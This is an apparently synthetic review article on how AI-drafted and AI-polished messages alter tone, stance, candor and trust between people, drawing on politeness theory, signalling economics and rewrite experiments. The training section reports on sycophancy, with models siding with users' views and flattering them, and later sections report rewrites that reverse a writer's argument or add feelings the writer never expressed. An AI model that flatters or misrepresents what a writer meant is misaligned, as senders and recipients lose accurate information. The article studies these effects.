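# How AI-drafted messages change tone, candor and trust between people

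## What AI-drafted correspondence is and how common it has become

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. An AI-drafted message is an email, comment or reply that such a system wrote in whole or in part. Phones and computers corrected spelling and predicted words long before chatbots, and by 2020 Gmail, Google's email service, was suggesting whole replies. The practice spread much further after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Researchers now study whether this help makes messages politer or warmer, whether people who use it still say what they think, and how recipients judge senders who use it.

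Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) proposed the definition above in *AI-Mediated Communication* and limited it to messages from one person to another. It excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because those assistants don't represent anyone, and the algorithms that rank a Facebook feed or filter email, because they affect communication only indirectly.

### Degrees of help

Hancock and colleagues described several dimensions along which AI help can vary. The two that matter most for written messages are magnitude, which is how much of the message the AI changes, and autonomy, which is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. In an invented example, Martin asks a colleague, Ruth, to take over the monthly sales report, and Ruth types: "No, I cant do the sales report this month. Its the third time youve asked and its your job not mine."

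| Degree of help | What Ruth supplies | What Martin receives |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Her email | "No, I can't do the sales report this month. It's the third time you've asked, and it's your job, not mine." |
| Smart reply | One tap, choosing among "Sure!", "Happy to help!" and "Sorry, I can't." | "Sorry, I can't." |
| Polishing | Her email and a request to polish it | "Hi Martin, I'm afraid I can't take on the sales report this month. This is the third time you have asked me, and the report is your responsibility." |
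| Full draft | "Say no to Martin about the report, nicely" | "Hi Martin, thank you for thinking of me! Unfortunately my schedule is full this month, so I can't take on the sales report. I'd be glad to help another time." |
| Agent | A standing instruction to deal with routine requests | An answer Ruth has not read, which could be a refusal or "Happy to help, you'll have it by Friday." |

A smart reply is a short ready-made answer that an app offers for one-tap sending. Polishing means asking an AI to rewrite a message the sender has already written, keeping its meaning. The five degrees do not quite form a single scale. Software composes every word of a smart reply, so its magnitude is high, but Ruth reads the whole reply and picks it herself. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, might send the same words without anyone checking them.

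Language models differ in how much they change a message when asked to polish it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, prompted several small language models with "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." One model changed about 10% of the original text and another changed 36%.

AI changes how a writer comes across roughly half as much when it works from the writer's full text rather than from notes, though the change is still considerable. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI then produced its own version from one of three inputs: a bare rating of how far the writer agreed, the writer's bullet points, or the writer's full paragraph. Writers could edit the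 result. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. Averaged over twenty 100-point scales, AI help moved their ratings by 10.5 points when the AI had only the agreement rating and by 10.2 when it had bullet points. With a full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points when the AI was told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it.

### Tone, stance and candor

Tone is how a message sounds, such as polite or rude, warm or cold, calm or angry. Stance is the position a writer takes on a question and how strongly they hold it. Candor is saying what one thinks, including what the recipient will not want to hear. Telling someone that one disagrees is a common example.

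Ruth's first email is curt in tone. Her stance is that she will not do the report and that it is Martin's job. She is candid, because she tells him so and adds that he keeps asking. Correcting the spelling changes none of this. The polished version changes only the tone. It is courteous, but Martin still learns that she thinks he is passing his own work to her.

In the full draft, Ruth still refuses for this month, but her view of whose job the report is has been left out, and the offer to help another time suggests the opposite view. The draft also adds a full schedule that Ruth never mentioned, which raises a question of sincerity, the match between what a message expresses and what the sender feels or believes. The smart reply also omits her complaint, but it contains nothing false.

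Stance can also change with little change in tone. If the polished email had ended with "the report might sit better with you", it would have been about as polite but much less firm.

Tone can also change separately from content in real rewrites. One of the comments that Chen and Chen had a model polish read "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and it came back as "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The rewrite keeps the prediction but drops the contempt and the claim about who will be to blame, so it is slightly less candid as well as softer in tone. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers found the AI-assisted writers friendlier and also more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points on each scale, so a friendlier tone did not mean that the writers seemed more moderate.

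### Where people get the help

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI help embedded in a messaging tool from drafts made in a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT. Email programs, messaging apps and phone keyboards now include writing assistants. In Gmail, Google's Gemini model drafts and rephrases messages, and Microsoft includes its assistant, Copilot, in Outlook and Word. Agents are the newest addition. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) lists OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, alongside Gemini among the tools that people already use to draft and revise sensitive business mail. It also describes email agents that answer messages through a mail service's programming interface.

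### How common it is

Researchers can rarely read private mail, so they estimate from two substitutes. One is text they can collect, which they examine for traces of AI. The other is the logs of AI companies, which record what people ask for. (What people say about their own use is a third kind of evidence, with its own problems.)

The best-known estimate from collected text comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 687,241 consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, along with corporate press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. By late 2024, about 18% of the complaint text showed signs of AI assistance. The figure for corporate press releases was up to 24% on one distribution service, Newswire, and about 16% on a larger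 rival, PRNewswire. The complaints are the closest to ordinary correspondence, since in each one a person is writing to an institution to get something done.

The method estimates the share of AI text across a whole collection of complaints instead of judging each one. It relies on the fact that language models overuse certain words. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) explains that a single AI text can be hard to tell from a human one, but the surplus of those words is clear across a large collection. The method calculates the share of AI text from where the words' frequency in the collection falls between their frequency in human text and in AI text. Liang and colleagues also ran the method on complaints from before ChatGPT existed, and it reported 1.5% AI text, which is a measure of its false alarms.

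Most newer estimates instead use a detector, a model that scores each text for signs of AI writing. Again, the method can estimate how common AI use is in a population but can't reliably identify who used it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-assisted messages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and that 2,000 of 10,000 messages had AI help. It flags 1,600 AI-assisted messages and 160 human ones, or 17.6% of the total. Anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the true share by subtracting 2% from 17.6% and dividing by the 78-point difference between the rates, which gives 20%. But the flags don't show which 160 messages were wrongly flagged, and 400 AI-assisted messages aren't flagged. The estimate also depends on accurate error rates, which change whenever a new AI model writes differently.

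That weakness affects how to read the 2024 figures. Liang and colleagues saw use climb steeply in 2023 and then level off, with the AI-assisted share of complaints rising only from 15.3% in August 2023 to 17.7% a year later. They suggested that the people inclined to use AI were already using it, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Later data suggest that growth continued, at least on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detector errors in the way just described, estimates that about one in four crawlable pages (those that automated programs can collect) contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

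A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), got a much lower number for almost the same moment, finding significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Much of the web is old, so the result depends heavily on which pages are sampled. The Pew figures are also raw detector results, not corrected for errors, which probably accounts for some of the gap as well. Pew ran some of its pages through a second detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But most pages were easy cases, and agreement was only 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

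Social media posts are a little closer to letters than web pages are. Pangram, which sells AI detection, collected about a million posts from users of its browser extension who agreed to share what they scrolled past. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram flagged 41% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as AI-written, but classified 98% of replies on the discussion site Reddit as human. People who install an AI detector are not a random sample of readers, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. It also fits earlier estimates of AI-written text that Chen and Chen cite, which were about 38% for the blogging and question-answering sites Medium and Quora and under 3% for Reddit. People seem to use AI far more to address an audience than to reply to one another.

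These detection estimates leave out very short messages, which give a detector too little text to judge. Pangram excluded anything under 50 words, PPC Land reported. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) did the same when they scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. Two-line emails and nearly all smart replies fall below that limit, and corrected spelling leaves no trace to detect. The estimates therefore mostly cover heavy polishing and full drafts of longer texts.

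Chat logs include requests of any length. In the main study of them, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations, so no researcher had to read them. Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work-related requests. Across all messages, requests to edit or critique text the user supplied were somewhat more common (10.6%) than requests for personal writing or communication from scratch (8%).

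Writing's share of ChatGPT use at work has held up since the 2025 study. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing accounted for 39.64% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's continuing data release. A 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing was the largest work use in all four countries, at 28% to 42%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than one billion.

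"Writing" is a broad category, though. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* describes it as running from polishing an email to drafting an essay. Few log studies separate out messages to other people. An early one that did, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), found that email editing made up at most 2.6% of queries in conversations that users had chosen to share. Those conversations came from the first months of ChatGPT and from an unusual group of users. Logs also don't show whether the user sent the result, or to whom.

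Requests to office software give a closer view of daily correspondence. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, classified 175,274 requests that people made to Microsoft's workplace chat assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter of the requests were to edit text. Over the summer of 2025, the broader category of refining existing content had grown from under 22% of requests to 28.5%, while drafting new content held steady. These counts exclude Copilot's help inside Outlook, so they probably understate its use in email. Refining was most common among people whose work consists largely of writing to others. It made up 38% of requests in real estate and property management, 35% in marketing and 32% in customer support, compared with 17% in software development.

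## Theories of why AI help would change tone and sincerity

Work in linguistics, economics and computer science gives reasons to expect that asking an AI to refine a message will do more than tidy it. Linguists study the effort that tact takes, economists study what readers can learn from a message once anyone can produce it, and computer scientists study the style that training gives a language model.

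### The effort of softening

Politeness theory starts from "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public image a person wants to keep up. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) divides face into positive face, the wish for others' approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act is something said, such as a criticism or refusal, that puts someone's standing or freedom at risk. Martin's request threatens Ruth's freedom, and by refusing it she puts his standing at risk.

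The theory gives every such act a weight:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. These have no agreed units, but made-up scores from 1 to 5 show how the sum works. If Ruth refuses a friend at the next desk, D might be 1, P 1 and R 3, for a weight of 5. If she refuses the same report to a director she has never met, D might be 4 and P 5, with R still 3, for a weight of 12.

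The more an act might offend the listener, the more the speaker softens it. When the risk is small, people speak plainly ("I can't do it"). As it grows, they turn to friendliness ("You know I'd normally love to"), then deference ("I'm so sorry, I'm afraid I won't be able to"), then hints ("This month is looking very full"). When the risk is great enough, they say nothing. The linguists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu saw the effect of power when they asked airline pilots how they would tell a colleague to change course around a thunderstorm. Captains overwhelmingly gave orders, while first officers hinted.

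Friendliness changes only a message's tone. Hedges such as "perhaps" or "I may be wrong" also weaken the writer's stance, a hint can leave the reader unsure whether the writer disagrees at all, and saying nothing leaves the disagreement out altogether.

Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* explains that Brown and Levinson assume people speak efficiently unless they have a reason not to, such as concern for face. A tactful refusal takes longer to write than a blunt one, so writers presumably stop softening when it is no longer worth the effort. With an AI, the tactful version takes no longer, so writers are likely to soften their messages more than they used to, and more than the threat to face calls for. The excess is likely to be largest between close colleagues, who used to skip the effort. The model also seldom has information about how close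 the writer and recipient are or which of them has more power, since a prompt like "polish this" doesn't include whether Martin is a friend or the director.

An overly soft message can mislead its recipient. If a friend suddenly writes very deferentially, the recipient may conclude that the friendship has cooled or that a large request is coming.

One weakness in the prediction is that AI removes only the effort of writing. A padded email still takes longer to read, and the reader can still miss a hint. Writers who check their drafts for these problems would cut the padding, so it should appear mainly where people send AI drafts unedited.

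Politeness theory is also contested. Dimitrova-Galaczi's review found that researchers had no agreed definition of politeness and often confused its everyday sense, good manners, with its technical sense, managing face. Some linguists think that politeness in many non-Western cultures mostly involves following social convention rather than choosing a strategy. Where convention fixes the polite form, as with Japanese honorifics, an AI might simply help people use it correctly.

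### What a message reveals when anyone can write it

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to education in 1973. Employers can't see ability directly, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree is evidence of ability. Similarly, a recipient can't see whether a sender cares, but a thoughtful note takes time and attention, which people who care are more willing to give.

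Suppose 200 people each have a reason to write to someone, and half of them care about that person. Without AI, 80% of those who care write a thoughtful note, and so do 20% of those who don't. With AI, the rates rise to 90% and 70%.

| | Carers who send a note | Others who send a note | Share of notes that come from carers | Share of non-senders who care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
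| With AI | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 90 of 160 (56%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Before any note arrives, the recipient should think there is a 50% chance that the sender cares. Without AI, a note raises that to 80%. With AI, a note raises it only to 56%, even if the sender cares and wrote every word alone, because the recipient can't tell which notes were written with AI. A recipient who doesn't know about AI still puts the chance at 80%. Not receiving a note lowers the recipient's estimate almost as much as it did before AI.

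Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give a formula for how readers judge a sender when they know that AI is a possibility but can't tell whether the sender used it. Their impression is the average of the impressions they would have of a known AI user and of someone known to have written alone, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example, suppose that the 100 people who would have written anyway still write by hand, and the 60 extra notes are written with AI. The chance that the sender cares is then still 80% for a handwritten note, but only 17% for an AI note, since 10 of the 60 come from people who care. Weighted by 100/160 and 60/160, the average is 56% again.

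On those assumptions, proof of AI use would count against the sender, because 17% is well below the 50% the recipient started with. If carers and others turned to AI equally often, an AI note would still be mild evidence of caring. Khadpe and colleagues argue for the second possibility, in which AI help makes a message weaker evidence without turning it into evidence of the opposite. They ask people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send a given message, then divide the first rating by the sum of the two. With equal numbers of warm and cold senders, that is the calculation in the table, 80 / (80 + 20). Their account also implies that AI help should make a boastful or blaming message weaker evidence that its sender is cold. Several experiments have tested such predictions by telling recipients that AI helped.

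The formula assumes that readers consider whether AI was used. Zhu and Molnar doubted this because people often overlook a relevant possibility until something draws their attention to it. In their experiment, readers who got no reminder about AI judged senders much as if the messages were human-written.

AI also reduces only the effort of wording a message. An offer to pay for the damage still costs the sender as much as before, so an apology that includes one should keep its value as a signal of sincerity.

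Senders may respond to AI help by doing more. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, modelled workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When less able workers buy it, abler ones must meet a higher standard to stand out, and unless AI is very cheap, the ablest work harder than they did before it existed. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is cheap, what they submit no longer reflects effort at all. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, modelled candidates who can also offer evidence that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial. Strong candidates who want to stand out turn to the trial first, but when standing out isn't worth it, they submit the same thing as everyone else. Both models are about ability, but the same logic applies to personal messages. Someone who wants to show real concern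 might write at greater length, mention things only a friend would know, or phone.

### Cover letters as a test

The best market evidence for the signaling account comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the platform's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. Proposals that workers had copied from their own earlier ones got no credit for engagement. Click data showed roughly how long each worker had spent on an application.

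Before ChatGPT, tailored proposals fit Spence's theory. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring enough that, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored (a typical-sized difference between proposals) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26.

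By the spring and summer of 2024, that value had dropped to about $15, and a higher-scoring proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Scores varied more in 2024 than before, so the change didn't come from proposals becoming more alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

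This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to isolating the cause. They studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave workers on certain paid plans a button that writes the application. Using the button raised the overlap in wording between letter and job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers whose letters had been least tailored gained most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a private reply from the employer fell by 52%.

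The fall also covered letters that workers had written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had help and so trusted all of them less. This corresponds to the 56% in the worked example. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and are much harder to fake. Most workers sent the tool's text with little or no editing, which the prediction of excess politeness also requires.

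The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing. In their simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring somewhat, so the simulation is an extreme case. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the tool's launch, but that doesn't show whether the same kinds of people got the jobs.

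Cover letters are a good test of the signaling account because money is at stake and the platform records what happened afterwards. They are a poorer guide to letters between friends. Employers know little about applicants, so the letter matters a lot. With the rates in the worked example, a recipient who is already 95% sure that a friend cares becomes 99% sure after a letter without AI and 96% sure with it. The signaling account therefore predicts the biggest loss between people who barely know each other.

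### How training shapes tone

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgments. Commonly, raters compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If raters tend to prefer agreeable, confident text, the model will produce more of it. Because millions of people use the same few models, their messages would then share that style, or register. A related result is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter whoever they respond to.

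Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some evidence about what users reward. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an OpenAI model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more flattering and one to be less flattering, while the fourth had no instructions. People rated the accuracy-first version lowest on respect and satisfaction, giving it 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.4 for the version without instructions. Yet it was the most reliable in separate tests, where it ended with the right answer 82% of the time after repeated pushback, compared with 60% for the version without instructions.

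The uninstructed model was already agreeable. It sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases on three standard tests where 50% would be neutral. When a user claimed to like a piece of writing, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed any difference. Instructing it to flatter did not raise people's ratings further, as one would expect if training had already made it about as agreeable as users like.

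The study didn't examine training, though, and its participants were not the raters whose choices shaped the model. The closest evidence on training is work by Sharma and colleagues, which Naveed and Fain cite for the finding that human preference data can reward agreement even when the agreeing answer is no more truthful. The study's instructions changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked a cool tone, the disagreement, or both. This matters because rewarding warmth would change only the tone of a model's writing, whereas rewarding agreement would also change its stance. The study also didn't measure confident wording, so it didn't test that part of the account.

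There is better evidence for a shared register. Chen and Chen cite work by Sourati and colleagues, who found that people's writing varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release, and that rewriting by a language model cuts this variation by 21% to 50%. Software trained to guess an author's traits from their writing was also less accurate on rewritten text. A recipient may lose some of the same clues about the sender. This narrowing fits the training account, but it could also come from the text the models first learned from.

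The effect of sycophancy also depends on whom the model flatters. When Ruth asks for a draft, she is the user, so the model should side with her. Training would then make her email sound friendlier but her case more one-sided, which fits the friendlier but more extreme writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. If she instead pastes in Martin's message and asks only for "a reply", the model has little besides his words to agree with, so a sycophantic one may side with him. Researchers have looked for this pattern in AI-written replies on Reddit.

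### Messages people would otherwise not send

Politeness theory also supports the opposite prediction, that AI help could make people more candid. People say nothing when a message seems too threatening to soften enough, so a tool that is good at softening should help them send some of those messages. Without the tool, Ruth might have done the report to avoid writing an awkward refusal. In that case, even a heavily padded "no" is more candid than agreeing.

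Suppose ten people want to turn down a request. Without AI, four refuse bluntly and six reluctantly agree. With AI, eight refuse gently. The average refusal is softer, and its wording may understate how strongly the writer feels, but twice as many people have said what they think. The size of the effect depends on why people agree when they would rather refuse. Help with wording will make much more difference to someone who can't find a tactful phrase than to someone who expects the recipient to be angry however they put it.

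Comparing a message before and after polishing can't show whether AI help affects people's willingness to speak up, because someone has already written the message. A proper test would have to let people stay silent, with and without AI help, and count how many speak up in each case.

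## Comparing messages before and after an AI rewrite

One way to study how AI help changes a message is to ask a model to improve something a person wrote, then compare the two versions. Nobody edits the result, so any difference comes from the model and the request. But this method can't show whether the writer would have sent the rewrite unchanged or put back a phrase the model had removed. Software also judges most of the texts, so the results show little about how human readers would react.

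### How much hostility survives polishing

People judge how angry, rude or upset a sender is partly from the wording of a message. Chen and Chen measured how much of that information AI polishing removes. They collected 33,841 English messages that people had already rated. These included tweets rated for strength of emotion and irony, requests rated for politeness, online comments rated for toxicity (hostility or abuse), and reactions to news stories rated for empathy and distress. As controls, they added messages labelled by topic and by whether they were positive or negative, two qualities that polishing should not change.

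Four small models, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen and one of Meta's Llama, then polished the messages. For comparison, software translated every message into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it.

For each signal, Chen and Chen trained a program on original messages and their human ratings to predict how people would rate a new message. They then used the program to score new messages before and after polishing.

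The "drunk moron" comment quoted earlier belongs to a pair that shows the effect of an AI rewrite. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, human raters scored one comment 0.17 and the other, which was openly hostile, 0.89. The trained reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93. It scored the versions polished by Llama 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile comment ended up with a slightly lower score than the other.

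Retention measures the same loss across all the messages:

retention = (correlation with human ratings after polishing) / (correlation before polishing)

The correlation is 1 if the program ranks the messages exactly as people did, and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to theirs. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 on Llama's versions, so 42% of it was retained.

For every 10% of a message that a model changed, retention of the signal fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for strength of emotion, 2.1 for distress, and less than 1 for irony, empathy and the two controls. The small drop for empathy is weak evidence that rewriting preserves it, because the program detected empathy poorly even in the originals (a correlation of 0.45), which left less room for a drop.

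Rewording alone does not explain the loss of toxicity. The translation software changed 21% of the text and kept 92% of the toxicity signal, while one of the Qwen models changed 25% and kept only 76%. The two kept almost the same share of the politeness signal (89% and 90%), so some of the loss of politeness may come from rewording of any kind.

Toxicity fell most in the most hostile comments. After Llama's polishing, the reader scored the most toxic fifth of comments 1.88 standard deviations lower, but the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, and repeated punctuation from 84% of those that had it. A careful editor would cut both, but they also show how angry the writer is. But polishing also made messages sound more distressed, especially those that had been calm.

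### Whether a reader can adjust

Chen and Chen distinguish between a shift and a collapse. In a shift, polishing makes every message sound politer by the same amount, say two points on a ten-point scale, so a reader who knew this could subtract two points and recover the original level of politeness. In a collapse, polishing turns a mildly rude message and a very rude one into nearly the same text, so knowing about the polishing would not help a reader tell them apart.

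To separate the two, they trained a new reader on polished messages. Its correlation with the human toxicity ratings was 0.533, compared with 0.345 for the reader trained on originals. Retraining therefore closed 39% of the gap to 0.830, and they count the rest as collapse. For politeness, it closed 54% of the gap. A more capable reader might recover more, but a language model told about the polishing closed only 6% of its own toxicity gap.

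If Ruth's colleagues all polished their emails with a model like Llama, Martin could learn that a courteous refusal may hide some irritation, but he would still struggle to tell who was mildly annoyed and who was furious. Chen and Chen simulated a similar problem on a platform that ranks senders by hostility, where half of the senders polish their messages. Among the most hostile senders, the ranking caught 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

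### How much depends on the model and the request

Qwen3-14B edited the least and kept nearly everything when given the ordinary request to polish. The table compares it with Llama, which edited the most, under four requests.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Llama: text changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 100% | 99% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
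| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 94% | 97% | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 63% | 28% | 42% |

With both Qwen and Llama, asking for correct grammar removed little of the signal, but asking for a professional tone removed a lot. Asking Qwen to keep the tone preserved the signal mainly because Qwen then changed almost nothing. Given the same request, Llama rewrote as heavily as before but lost less of the signal.

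All four models are much weaker than the assistants most people use, so these percentages may not carry over to ChatGPT or Gemini. Larger models do not necessarily edit lightly, though. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three leading commercial models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed interviews. He measured 13 features of style, and all three models shifted each one in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and emotional words by 14%. For example, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". The average effect size was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini; researchers usually call 0.8 large.

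Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The instruction did more to stop them from adding emotional words than from removing "I". It could also backfire, as when one writer described cheering up a stranger online and feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude, asked to keep the writer's voice, wrote "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy." The writer had not mentioned pride or accomplishment. Van Nuenen chose his examples for their large changes, so this one is not typical, but it affects sincerity as well as style because the message now describes feelings its sender may not have had.

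His stories show that large models also make people's writing more formal. Because the stories did not test hostility, they don't show whether large models hide anger as thoroughly as Llama did.

### Changes in stance

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the argument. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare the human revisions with the AI ones.

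GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku each received the students' first drafts and the expert's comments. Each model made five kinds of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" revision, a grammar correction, an expansion, and a completion of the essay from its first paragraph. Software then converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' own revisions shifted their essays' embeddings a short way in various directions, while the models' edits shifted them much further and nearly all in the same direction.

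One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude, asked only to revise the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The tone hardly changed, so a writer skimming for rudeness or awkward phrasing could easily miss these changes.

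The evidence on small edits is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The prompt for the "minimal" edit asked for a new version: "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". In one set of measurements, those edits moved the essays by an embedding distance of 0.23 to 0.35, while grammar edits by two of the models moved them by only 0.04 and 0.05. The expert's comments also mattered, because they covered content as well as wording. In another set, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays about a third as far when they corrected grammar without the comments. A plain request to fix grammar therefore looks fairly safe on average, with occasional serious errors. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of changed conclusions, but embedding distance can't show how often conclusions changed, because it also reflects style.

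*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures stance more directly. The researchers took Twitter posts that people had labelled as for or against something, such as feminism or action on climate change. They asked nine models to improve the posts, polish them or make them more engaging, and to keep the user's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers, programs trained to sort texts, then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers used only posts whose originals the classifiers had sorted correctly.

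Many posts switched sides when AI rewrote them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, 61% of the posts against feminism became favourable, while 0.4% of the favourable posts went the other way. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model in the group, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. For posts about Hillary Clinton, Luna changed 2.3% from against to in favour and 0.5% from in favour to against. When the models turned short arguments about the death penalty into posts, most changes were from support to opposition.

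Tsirtsis and colleagues left rewrites that reversed the writer's position out of their main analysis, because they assumed few people would post them. The positions in the remaining posts still shifted, usually in the same direction as in the excluded ones. Writers are less likely to notice these shifts, which makes them the more worrying result for everyday use.

Some of this drift may be a change in tone. The classifiers compare each post with typical posts from either side. If people who oppose feminism often write angrily, removing the anger could make a post look more favourable to feminism even if its argument is intact. The scores moved as expected when the researchers gave the models an ideological viewpoint to adopt, so the classifiers respond to opinion to some extent, but that check doesn't show how much of the drift comes from tone.

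Drafting from a bare opinion produces a different distortion. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked a model to argue for a position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument without seeing the instruction and chose the position it expressed. Over 112 debate topics, GPT-5.4 tended to identify moderate views as strong ones. It recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7% and "disagree" only 13.6%.

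A small comparison with human readers suggested that part of that error comes from the reading rather than the writing. Still, the finding fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which people found AI-assisted writers more extreme, but not the one by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays. This may be because Liu's model had a side to argue, whereas those writers were answering an open question.

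### Losing a writer's usual style

A recipient who knows someone well can compare a message with how that person normally writes. If Ruth is usually chatty, Martin can tell from a three-sentence email that something is wrong. That comparison becomes harder if an AI gives all her emails the same style.

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested how much of a writer's style remains after a rewrite. They trained software to recognise authors from their past writing, then checked whether it could still identify them after a small Qwen model rewrote new messages to be clearer and more professional. For 50 bloggers, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%, where guessing would score 2%. For 20 employees of Enron, the US energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 18.8%, where guessing would score 5%.

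The Enron emails contained signatures and quoted text, which made authors easier to identify before the rewrite. Without them, the fall in identification was smaller but still large, at 39 points. GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model caused losses of 52 to 61 points on the blogs and emails, so the effect was not limited to one small model. Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice did not prevent most of the loss, but a conventional grammar corrector caused a loss of only 15 points on the blogs.

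The software identified all 20 bloggers when it had eight original posts from each. When the posts had been rewritten, the share it identified levelled off at about half, even as it was given more of them.

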